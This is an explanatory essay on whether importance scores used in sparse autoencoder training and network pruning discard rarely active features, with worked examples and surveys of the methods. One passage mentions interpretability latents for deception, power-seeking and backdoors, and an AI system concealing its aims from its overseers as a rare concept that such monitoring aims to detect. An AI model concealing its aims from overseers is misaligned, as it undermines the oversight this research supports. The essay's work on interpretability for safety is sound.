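# Do Importance Scores in Sparse Autoencoder Training Discard Rare Safety-Relevant Features?

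## Sparse autoencoders, rare features and what it means to discard one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Since 2023 researchers have used it to find units that respond to Arabic script, to the Golden Gate Bridge and to deception. SAEs are trained to perform well on average over millions or billions of tokens of text. Some training methods also score each unit by how often it is active, or by how much it helps, and drop the units that score low. An important concept that rarely appears in the text could add little to average performance, and its unit could score low on either measure.

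### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. If one feature is present with strength 2 and another with strength 1, the activation is twice the first direction plus the second.

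Models seem to have many more features than their vectors have dimensions. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a model can use those if it tolerates some interference between features. This way of representing features is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that rarely occur rarely overlap, so packing them together causes little interference. That large language models work like this is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding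 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that neurons responding to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for superposition, can also arise without it.

An SAE is meant to undo the packing. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function that sets most of the outputs to zero. Each output is called a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. The second half, the decoder, assigns each latent a direction and adds up those directions, weighted by the latents' values, to reconstruct the original vector. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", but the two need separate names here because the question is whether each feature of the model gets a latent at all.

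Training adjusts both halves to make a loss small on average over a large sample of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the first term is the squared distance between them. S(f) is a penalty on the latents' values f, and λ sets its weight. In the original version, S(f) is the sum of the values, known as an L1 penalty.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Take a model whose activations have four numbers, a dictionary of eight latents, and the word "signature" in a story about a forged contract. The activation is (3.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8). Five latents are at zero and three are active:

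| Latent | Value | Direction | Extra squared error on this token without it | Assumed firing rate | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 9.60 | 1 in 100 | 0.096 |
| Narrative prose | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.36 | 1 in 50 | 0.067 |
| Forgery | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.76 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000076 |

The weighted directions add up to (3.0, 1.2, 2.2, 0.8), which differs from the true vector by a squared error of 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.06, so the loss on this token is 0.11. Removing the forgery latent would lower the penalty by 0.01 but raise the error by 0.76, increasing the loss on this token by 0.75. The last column shows each latent's reconstruction contribution, which is how much the average error over all the data would grow without that latent, assuming for simplicity that every occurrence looked like this one. The forgery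 latent's contribution is close to zero.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, a number known as L0. Designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low:

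- ReLU autoencoders set negative encoder outputs to zero and rely on the L1 penalty to push the rest down.
- TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latents on each token and set all others to zero.
- BatchTopK autoencoders, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that one token may use a single latent and another more than eighty.
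- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, have a separate learned threshold for each latent, zero everything below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation by itself; on language models they borrow the BatchTopK limit.

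### What "rare" can mean

When people say that SAEs neglect rare features, "rare" may mean that a concept seldom occurs in the training text, that a latent seldom fires, or that a feature accounts for a small share of the total reconstruction. In the table above, the forgery latent has both the lowest firing rate and the smallest reconstruction contribution, but the other latents rank differently on the two measures. The narrative prose latent fires twice as often as the contract law latent but contributes less. The differences can be much larger in real dictionaries.

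In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a one-layer model and found a latent whose firing rate was close to the frequency of its concept in the text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired. The latent missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead. The concept was spread over several latents, each of which fired less often than the script appeared.

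The gap between how often a latent fires and how often its concept appears can widen as a dictionary grows. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent in a 300-latent dictionary that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. The matching latent in a 1,000-latent dictionary no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name had replaced it there. This is called absorption. A specific latent fires on some of the inputs a general latent should cover, and the general latent doesn't. Female words were as common in the stories as before, but a rule that judged latents by firing rate would score the general latent lower.

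Latents that rarely fire can still account for most of the reconstruction. Some models produce enormous activation values at a few positions, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lay along the single strongest direction. The figure dropped to 3% when they left out the first position. The 62 latents that reconstructed this direction fired almost exclusively at that position, so they are active on roughly one token per text but together account for nearly all of what a variance-based score measures.

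A large share of reconstruction is also a poor guide to content. In Qwen-2.5-7B, another open model, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained. Anyone arguing about "importance" has to say which of these quantities they mean, and the same applies to the saliency scores that researchers use to prune whole networks.

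### Ways to lose a feature

The model itself may not represent a rare feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of partial representation, in which a toy model represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. Those omissions come from the model, so no change to the SAE's training would fix them. The discussion below covers only features that the model does represent.

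In the simplest failure, no latent ever forms for the feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a set of bird photographs. The latents matched to "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper's explanation is that too few photographs contain the trait for a dedicated latent to form. That is plausible, but one failed match does not rule out other causes, such as the trait being hard to see. Bricken and colleagues similarly hypothesised that features with low firing rates in language models are harder to discover because they appear less often in the training data. They warned that finding these features might take a substantial fraction of the language model's own training corpus. Their larger dictionaries kept yielding rarer latents, which suggests that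 the smaller ones had missed some features.

A latent can also form and then disappear during training. Some methods mask latents that score badly, and others recycle them. Bricken and colleagues reset latents that had stayed silent for 12,500 training steps, about 100 million tokens at their batch size, to point toward inputs that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly. The harshness of such a rule depends almost entirely on how long a latent must stay silent before it is reset. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would be expected to fire about a thousand times in 100 million, so this rule would hardly ever reset it. If the window were a thousand times shorter, the latent would often be reset.

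A researcher can also filter out a latent after training, often with good reason. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired about once in ten million tokens. They could interpret almost none of these and concluded that the cluster was an artefact of training. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found that over half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired at once on one input, so they did not represent thousands of separate rare concepts.

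It is hard to decide how rarely a latent must fire to count as dead. Barez and colleagues mention a firing rate of 0.01% as a level below which researchers may call a latent dead, adding that the threshold should depend on the setting. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead only if it did not fire once in ten million tokens. A latent that fired 500 times in that sample would not be dead by their definition, but it would fall below the 0.01% threshold. In one of the runs that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the latents in the higher-frequency cluster, nearly all of which they could interpret, fired around once in 100,000 tokens. That rate is a tenth of the 0.01% threshold, so discarding every latent below the threshold would have removed much of what was worth keeping.

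A dead latent is usually just an unused slot, so it does not by itself show that a feature was lost. Under the ten-million-token test, about 65% of latents were dead in the 34-million-latent dictionary, compared with 2% in the smallest. To count a dead latent as a loss, one would have to show that it used to respond to something, or that the model has a feature that no latent covers.

The distinction between these failures matters because they need different repairs. If the full dictionary still exists, researchers can undo a post-training filter in an afternoon. Fixing a bad reset rule requires retraining with a better one. A feature that never got a latent may need more data, a larger dictionary or a different learning method.

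### When a loss amounts to a bias

Every dictionary omits some features, so a missing rare feature is little evidence that a method is systematically biased against rare features. A method has this bias if, among features with the same effect per occurrence, it is less likely to keep the rarer ones.

Suppose one feature occurs on 1% of tokens and another on one token in 100,000, and each reduces the squared error by 0.76 whenever it occurs. An unbiased method would keep both equally often. A method that ranks latents by reconstruction contribution gives the first a score of 0.0076 and the second 0.0000076. To score the same, the rarer feature would have to reduce the error a thousand times as much per occurrence. Because the error is squared, it would have to be about 32 times as strong whenever it appears, assuming its direction does not overlap with other latents' directions.

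Because the definition holds the effect fixed, a method that discards weak features at every frequency is not biased in this sense, even if rare features happen to be weak more often. The definition also refers to chance, because a given latent may be missing from one run just by bad luck. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, and that the rare or context-specific ones vary most. Showing a bias therefore takes repeated runs, or at least many features of different frequencies and similar strength.

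The basic loss does not obviously have such a bias. The L1 penalty applies only when a latent is active, so a rare latent's total penalty shrinks along with its benefit. In the example, the forgery latent has a benefit of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.01 each time forgery occurs, whether that is once a day or once a year. With unlimited latents and training, it should be kept. Frequency starts to matter when features compete for a limited number of latents, or when training stops before the slow ones have formed. On the second point, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average update to its decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. With plain gradient descent, the same error in a feature a thousand times rarer is corrected a thousand times more slowly. This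 difference in speed biases what the dictionary contains only if training ends too soon.

The concern is that the rare features include the ones safety researchers most want to find. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code and dangerous content such as bioweapons, so SAEs can find such concepts. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting concepts researchers have already named, and are strongest at discovering unknown ones. If they are right, gaps in an SAE's dictionary do the most harm when researchers don't already know what to look for.

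It is reasonable to guess that safety concepts are rare in web text, but whether they are depends heavily on how narrowly one defines them. Working instructions for making a pathogen must be a minute part of what people post online. Lying is common in novels, court reports and gossip, though an AI system concealing its aims from the people who oversee it is a much rarer subject. Latents can also be broader than the behaviour of interest. The security-vulnerability latent that Templeton and colleagues describe fires on both flawed code and abstract discussion of such flaws, which would make it more frequent than the flaws alone. Rarity therefore has to be checked for each concept, by labelling a sample of the training text and counting how often the concept appears.

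## How pruning research scores the importance of weights and units

Since the late 1980s, researchers have deleted parts of trained neural networks to make them smaller, faster or less likely to memorise their training data. They usually train an oversized network, give each part a saliency score, delete the lowest-scoring parts, and train the rest a little longer. The parts can be single weights or whole units. The forgery latent's reconstruction contribution is also a saliency score, and pruning researchers have worked out in some detail what such scores measure and how much they depend on frequency.

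### The change in average loss

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. Most later scores approximate this quantity, averaged over the training examples.

If a unit has no effect when it isn't firing, its exact importance score is its firing rate times the average amount it lowers the loss per firing. Suppose unit A fires on 1 example in 10 and lowers the loss by 0.01 each time, while unit B fires on 1 example in 100,000 and lowers the loss by 5. B's effect per firing is 500 times A's, but A's score is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and B's is 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005. A scores 20 times higher, so pruning by this score would remove B first.

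To compare other scores on the same pair, suppose both units have an activation of 1 when they fire, never fire together, and feed one output with a squared-error loss. A's weight into that output is 0.1 and B's is 2.24. The output misses its target by 0.1 on every example, too high as often as too low. Deleting a unit then raises the squared error, on average, by the square of its weight, which gives the 0.01 and the 5.

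The exact score takes a lot of computation because it requires a separate run through the data for every part. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, computed it for the 4,224 filters of an image classifier by deleting them one at a time. Finding the best set of filters to delete would have taken 2^4224 evaluations. They used the exact ranking as an "oracle" to test scores that take less computation.

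### Scores based on curvature

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the change in loss without deleting anything. They used a Taylor series, which predicts a function's nearby values from its slope and curvature at the current point. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the average loss E changes by

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (for i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

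Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature along it, and hᵢⱼ measures how much weights i and j interact. The matrix of all the h values is the Hessian.

Le Cun and colleagues kept only the second sum. The first vanishes if training has reached a minimum, where every slope is zero. The third vanishes if deleting several weights costs exactly the sum of what each deletion costs alone. The higher-order terms vanish if the loss is quadratic near the minimum. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, which leaves

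saliency of weight k = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

How often an input is active affects its weight's saliency through the curvature. For a weight that carries an input x into a unit, the curvature on one example is x² times a factor that depends on the unit's effect on the loss. Le Cun and colleagues average this over the training set, and examples where x is zero add nothing. If one input is active a tenth as often as another, at the same strength, its weight gets a tenth of the saliency, other things equal.

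For a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the loss predicted by the approximation agreed with the actual loss until about 800 parameters had been removed. Beyond that, the terms the approximation neglected began to matter.

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the interactions back. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, sets weight q to zero and works out how the other weights should change to keep the loss as low as possible. The remaining increase in loss is the score:

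saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

The term [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. If the weights don't interact, the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. If two weights each have a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9, the new score is 19% of the Optimal Brain Damage score, because adjusting either weight can compensate for most of the effect of removing the other.

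Hassibi and Stork tested this on XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed, and in the case they show, retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time. The four XOR patterns were equally common, so rarity did not cause those mistakes.

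Their Hessian is still an average over training examples, and readjusting the other weights does little to preserve a rare function. Suppose a third unit, C, fires on 1 example in 10, including every example on which B fires. Adjusting C to compensate for the loss of B would make the output worse on 9,999 of every 10,000 examples where C fires. The best readjustment therefore removes only about 1/10,000 of the error that deleting B causes.

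### Activation times gradient

Optimal Brain Damage drops the slope term, but a popular family of cheaper scores is built on it. Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit's output, set to 1 when open and 0 when closed, and used the slope of the error with respect to the gate to estimate what closing it would do. Because the gate multiplies the activation, that slope equals the activation times the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. Molchanov and colleagues reached the same product in 2016 from a first-order Taylor series. For a unit with activation h and a loss C, their score is

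saliency of the unit = average over examples of |h · ∂C/∂h|

In a fully trained network, the product averages to about zero across examples, because raising the activation would help on some and hurt on others. Taking the absolute value on each example before averaging keeps these effects from cancelling. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common variant for weights that averages first and then takes the absolute value, which leaves little to rank by if training has fully converged.

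A silent unit has h = 0, so this score also equals the firing rate times the average score per firing. It can penalize strong, rare units more than the exact score does, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change and deleting a strong unit is a large one. In the example, the product is 0.02 each time A fires and 0.447 each time B fires. B therefore scores 22 times as high as A per firing, down from 500 times under the exact score, and A's overall average is 447 times B's, up from 20 times.

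Small samples put rare units at a further disadvantage. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) squared the product instead of taking its absolute value, and used 30 batches of 256 images between rounds of pruning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A unit with B's firing rate would be silent in all 30 batches about 93% of the time. It would then score zero, apart from what a running average carries over from earlier rounds.

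Running averages also give less weight to older data. Mozer and Smolensky kept 80% of the old score at each update. If each update covered only a small batch, a unit that didn't fire for 20 batches would drop to about 1% of its former score. Some rules for training SAEs, such as Adaptive Temporal Masking, also keep running scores.

These first-order scores do well by the usual standard, which is correlation with the oracle. On a bird-species classifier, the 2016 score had a within-layer rank correlation of 0.73 with the oracle, against 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for weight size. The 2019 paper reports correlations above 0.93 on ImageNet networks. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) notes that many pruning methods now rely on first-order gradients, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the same product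 in interpretability to find the parts of a network that produce a given feature. But the oracle is itself an average over the data, so a high correlation with it is not evidence that a score measures the importance of rare units well by any other standard.

### Magnitude, firing rate and Wanda

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights and uses no data. Hassibi and Stork point out that this amounts to assuming the same curvature for every weight. In the example, B's weight is 22 times larger than A's, so magnitude pruning keeps B.

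Frequency can still affect weight size during training. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty of λw² that pulls every weight toward zero. If an input of strength 1 is on with probability p, and its ideal weight without the penalty is w*, then under squared error the weight settles at w* · p/(p + λ). With λ at 0.0001, A keeps 99.9% of its weight and B keeps 9%. B's weight falls from 2.24 to 0.20, which is still twice A's, but the weight of a somewhat rarer or weaker unit would drop below A's.

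*Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used firing rate alone. It deleted neurons whose share of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, on the reasoning that a neuron that rarely fires contributes very little. This score ignores how much a neuron contributes when it does fire. In the 2016 comparison by Molchanov and colleagues, its within-layer correlation with the oracle was 0.35 on the bird network and −0.06 on a network trained on ImageNet, so it is a poor guide even to average loss. It can still produce good compressed networks. Hu and colleagues used it to shrink an image classifier by a factor of 2.59, and after retraining, the classifier's top-5 accuracy was 89.8%, up from 88.4%.

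For large language models, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations". The score of the weight from input j to output i is

saliency = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. Removing the weight changes output i by Wᵢⱼ times the input on each token. Squaring those changes and adding them up gives exactly the square of the score. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that tries to preserve each layer's outputs instead of the final loss. Weights compete only with others that feed the same output.

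Scoring weights by their inputs as well as their magnitude makes a large difference. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of Meta's open language model LLaMA-7B, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, which uses both, and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to Wanda's score.

The norm in Wanda's score mixes how often an input is active with how strong it is, so an input that is 10,000 times rarer than another but 100 times stronger has the same norm. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) are therefore only partly right when they describe Wanda as picking out weights that are both large and frequently used. Sun and colleagues designed the score with strength in mind,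 because a few input dimensions in large language models take values about 100 times the typical size.

The scores also depend on how much text is sampled. Sun and colleagues normally used 128 text sequences, but the perplexity was still 7.66 with only one. If a sequence has 2,000 tokens, an input with B's firing rate would fire two or three times in 128 sequences and probably not at all in one. If it never fired, its weights would score zero, and removing them would hardly change the perplexity because the input is active so rarely.

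Wanda does not necessarily harm rare features. Under superposition, a rare feature is a direction spread over many inputs that common features also use. The rare feature's weights can score high because common features activate the same inputs. Borobia and colleagues found that latents with low firing rates survived pruning better than frequent ones. The argument that rare features score low because they fire rarely applies more directly to an SAE, where a rule scores each latent separately.

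For A and B, the scores come out as follows, with Wanda's norm taken over a million examples:

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change in average loss | 0.001 | 0.00005 | A, by 20 times |
| Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.001 | 0.00005 | A, by 20 times |
| Activation times gradient | 0.002 | 0.0000045 | A, by 447 times |
| Firing rate | 0.1 | 0.00001 | A, by 10,000 times |
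| Wanda | 31.6 | 7.1 | A, by 4.5 times |
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 2.24 | B, by 22 times |

Wanda's smaller margin comes from the square root in its formula. Squared, it is the same factor of 20.

### What an averaged score inherits

Any importance score averaged over data depends on how often each kind of example appears and on how the loss function weights errors. Mozer and Smolensky saw the effect of the loss function in a small network that learned a rule covering 15 of 16 input patterns and an exception covering the last one. One hidden unit handled the rule and another the exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, which reversed the ranking. The network learned the exception last, so its remaining error was larger there, and the slope of a squared error grows with the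 error. Mozer and Smolensky called the second ranking incorrect because they wanted a simple network that captured the rule, but someone who cared about the exception might have preferred it.

Le Cun and colleagues found a similar mismatch between loss and accuracy in their digit-recognition network. When they removed several large groups of parameters from an earlier version, including an entire layer, the squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, but the network misclassified fewer new digits. They concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

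An average loss can also hide harm to a small group. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, applied the Taylor series to each group in a dataset separately. At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' slopes cancel when weighted by size, but each slope need not be zero. If two groups make up 99% and 1% of the data, the small group's slope is 99 times as steep as the large group's and points the other way. Deleting a weight could then raise the small group's loss by 0.99 and lower the large group's by 0.01, to first order, without changing the average. Optimal Brain Damage discards this first-order term. Pruning could equally help the small group, and the effect disappears if the network fits both groups perfectly, so the proof shows only that pruning can harm the small group. Tran and colleagues did measure such harm in pruned face classifiers.

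This doesn't make the scores wrong for their stated purpose. Over a million examples, A reduces total loss by 1,000 and B reduces it by 50. If only one can be kept, keeping A gives the lower average loss, so a score that ranked B first would be a bad estimate of importance for that purpose. Any objection must therefore be to the goal of minimizing average loss or to the data used to measure it.

Reweighting the data can change the ranking. If each example on which B fires counts 20 times, the two units tie, and if it counts 100 times, B scores five times as high as A. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (2023) proposes a score to which every data point contributes equally, but that alone would not help B, because A fires on 10,000 times as many data points. The weighting has to favour the rare examples, which requires knowing which ones they are, so reweighting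 is little help with concepts nobody has thought to look for.

Ranking units by their average saving per firing avoids the need to choose examples, and it puts B ahead by a factor of 500. But the average is noisy for units that rarely fire. B fires about ten times in a million examples, and a useless unit that happened to fire on a few unusual examples could score just as well. The ranking might therefore promote latents like the near-silent ones that Bricken and colleagues could not interpret. To be workable, it would need enough data for every unit to fire many times, which for B means tens of millions of examples.

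## The rules that decide which latents a sparse autoencoder keeps

In *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, Li and Ren (2025) apply the logic of network pruning to SAE training. Their method, Adaptive Temporal Masking, gives every latent a running importance score and randomly switches off low-scoring latents during training. Most SAEs instead choose latents afresh on every token and intervene only when a latent has been inactive for a long time. A few methods prune the dictionary after training. Some of these rules heavily penalize latents that fire rarely, while others have little effect on them.

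### Adaptive Temporal Masking

The method keeps two running averages for each latent and updates both after every batch. For a latent with activation f and a reconstruction error L, they are

size(t) = β · size(t−1) + (1 − β) · (average of |f| over the batch)

gradient(t) = β · gradient(t−1) + (1 − β) · |∂L/∂f|

and the score is their product:

importance(t) = size(t) · gradient(t)

The constant β sets how slowly old values fade. Li and Ren also track how often each latent fires, but they don't include that number in the score. Frequency still affects the score, because the average size counts every token on which the latent doesn't fire as a zero.

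The score is closely related to the activation-times-gradient saliency used in pruning. The pruning score multiplies activation by gradient on each example and then averages the products, while this score averages each quantity first and then multiplies the averages. Its effect on rare latents depends on how the average gradient treats tokens where the latent is inactive, which the paper doesn't specify. A latent has a gradient even on those tokens, since increasing its activation slightly would still change the error. If those gradients are included, the average gradient depends little on how often the latent fires, and the score falls in proportion to the firing rate. If they are counted as zero, both averages shrink and the score falls with the square of the firing rate. Units A and B from the pruning examples fire on 1 example in 10 and 1 in 100,000. A's score is 447 times B's in the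 first case, as it was under the pruning score, and about 4.5 million times B's in the second.

After scoring, the method sets a threshold θ at the mean of all the scores plus c standard deviations. However the scores are distributed, at most half of the latents can lie above the mean plus one standard deviation, and at most a fifth above the mean plus two. With c in that range, much of the dictionary is always below the threshold, and periodic pruning phases raise it further. Each latent below the threshold then faces a random draw:

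chance of being masked = 1 − exp(−r · (θ − importance)/θ)

A masked latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Latents that score above the threshold are not masked, and a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents are exempt even if they fall below it. Masking begins only after a warm-up period, in which all latents can activate and build up their first scores.

The published settings make this less severe than it sounds. Li and Ren trained on 5 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 2,440 batches. A latent that fires once per million tokens would fire about five times in the whole run, some 488 batches apart. Over such a gap, a running average with β at 0.99 falls to 0.7% of its value. (The paper gives β as 0.9 in its description of the method and 0.99 in its experimental settings. With 0.9, practically nothing would be left.) The latent's score is therefore near zero each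 time it fires again, however useful it was last time. But with r at 0.5, as in the paper, even a latent with a score of zero has only a 39% chance of being masked. If the method draws a new mask for each batch, as its notation suggests, the latent would still learn from about three of its five occurrences.

So the rule slows the training of rare latents more than it deletes them. It is biased against them in the sense defined earlier, since a common latent with the same effect per occurrence could clear the threshold and never be masked. But in this run, having only five occurrences to learn from would have been a larger obstacle than the mask. At a harsher setting, with r at 5, the rule would mask a zero-scoring latent 99% of the time, which is close to removing it.

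### Absorption, and who loses by it

Li and Ren designed the method to reduce absorption, which their paper explains with a simple example. On the word "elephant", an SAE should activate one latent for elephants and another for words starting with E. If the two directions are perpendicular and each latent has a value of 1, the L1 penalty sums them to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with a value of 1.41. Training favours the smaller total, so the elephant latent comes to represent both features and the "starts with E" latent stops activating on elephants.

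Li and Ren measured this by looking for words whose first letter was detected by a supervised classifier and missed by the main latents for that letter, even though another latent carried the information. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, their method had a mean absorption score of 0.0068, compared with 0.1402 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.0114 for a JumpReLU one. For words starting with E, their method scored 0.0069 and the TopK autoencoder scored 0.3364.

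The comparison with TopK is hard to interpret because Adaptive Temporal Masking had an L0 (the number of latents active on an average token) of 3,280, while TopK had an L0 of 40. Pressure to use few latents causes absorption, so a dictionary with 82 times as many active latents should have less of it under almost any rule. The paper's results also include an unlabelled column, probably the standard L1 autoencoder, with an L0 of 8,724 and an absorption score of only 0.0161. JumpReLU, with an L0 of 2,666, is a fairer comparison, and Adaptive Temporal Masking improves on its absorption score by about 40%. TopK did better at sparse probing, a test of whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept, with 77% accuracy against 72%.

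None of these tests involved rare concepts, since every probing task had at least 20% positive examples. With an L0 of 3,280 in a dictionary of 16,384, the average latent was also active on a fifth of all tokens, and more latents were active at once than the model's activations have dimensions (2,304). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the rule would treat rarely active latents in a sparser dictionary.

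In absorption, the rarer latent keeps firing on its inputs while the general latent stops firing on them. Anyone monitoring only the general latent would miss those inputs, but the information is still in the dictionary.

If a specific latent has absorbed part of a broader one, and a frequency rule then removes the specific latent, the dictionary can lose the broader feature on those inputs too. Say a forgery latent has absorbed part of a latent for crime. On a forged contract only the forgery latent fires, so if a filter has deleted it for firing too seldom, nothing in the dictionary marks the text as criminal. Random masking might protect against this. Whenever an elephant latent is masked, the "starts with E" latent has to cover elephants or leave an error, so training encourages it to keep firing on them. This may be part of why Li and Ren saw so little absorption, though the unequal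 L0 makes it impossible to tell. If so, the drawback is that the specific latent misses updates while it is masked.

### Choosing latents token by token

On each token, TopK keeps the k latents with the largest values, regardless of how often they fire on other tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. In the forged-contract example, the values were 3 for contract law, 2 for narrative prose and 1 for forgery. TopK keeps the forgery latent if k is 3 but drops it if k is 2, even if forgery comes up in every other sentence of the training data.

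Frequency matters indirectly, through learning. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction on that token, so one that starts with a poor direction may never enter the top k and never improve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, say that TopK tends to produce dead concepts for this sort of reason, and they vary the number of latents kept with the input. Their rule, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from all the scores, chosen so that the positive remainders add up to 1. Scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 are all kept, with remainders of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, only the first is kept. A weak latent can thus be kept on a token where the other latents are also weak, but not where one of them is strong.

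A different complaint about TopK is that a latent's size is a poor guide to what it does. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that changes of the same size to a model's activations could differ in their effect on its predictions by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. Their gradient-aware TopK ranks the latents on each token by

value · (1 + β · |slope|)

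where the slope is how fast the model's next-token loss changes along the latent's decoder direction. They set β to 100,000, and the average slopes they report are around 0.00002 to 0.00003. If the slope on the forged contract were 0.0001 for forgery and 0.00001 for the other two latents, the scores would be 11 for forgery, 6 for contract law and 4 for narrative prose. The forgery latent would go from last to first.

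In Olmo and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the median latent under this rule fired on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% under plain TopK at the same L0 of 32. Selecting by influence therefore does not necessarily favour common latents, although the dictionary also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. They trained on only about 14 million tokens, too few to show what happens to a concept that occurs once in a million. Next-token loss is also a rough proxy for safety relevance, because a model might represent that a user is lying without the next word depending on it.

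### Selecting latents after training

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the slope differently. They train a Matryoshka autoencoder, score its most general latents by activation times slope, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. They copy that set's encoder directions into a new autoencoder, freeze them, and reinitialize everything else randomly. After seven rounds of this on Gemma-2-2B, their core was the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds.

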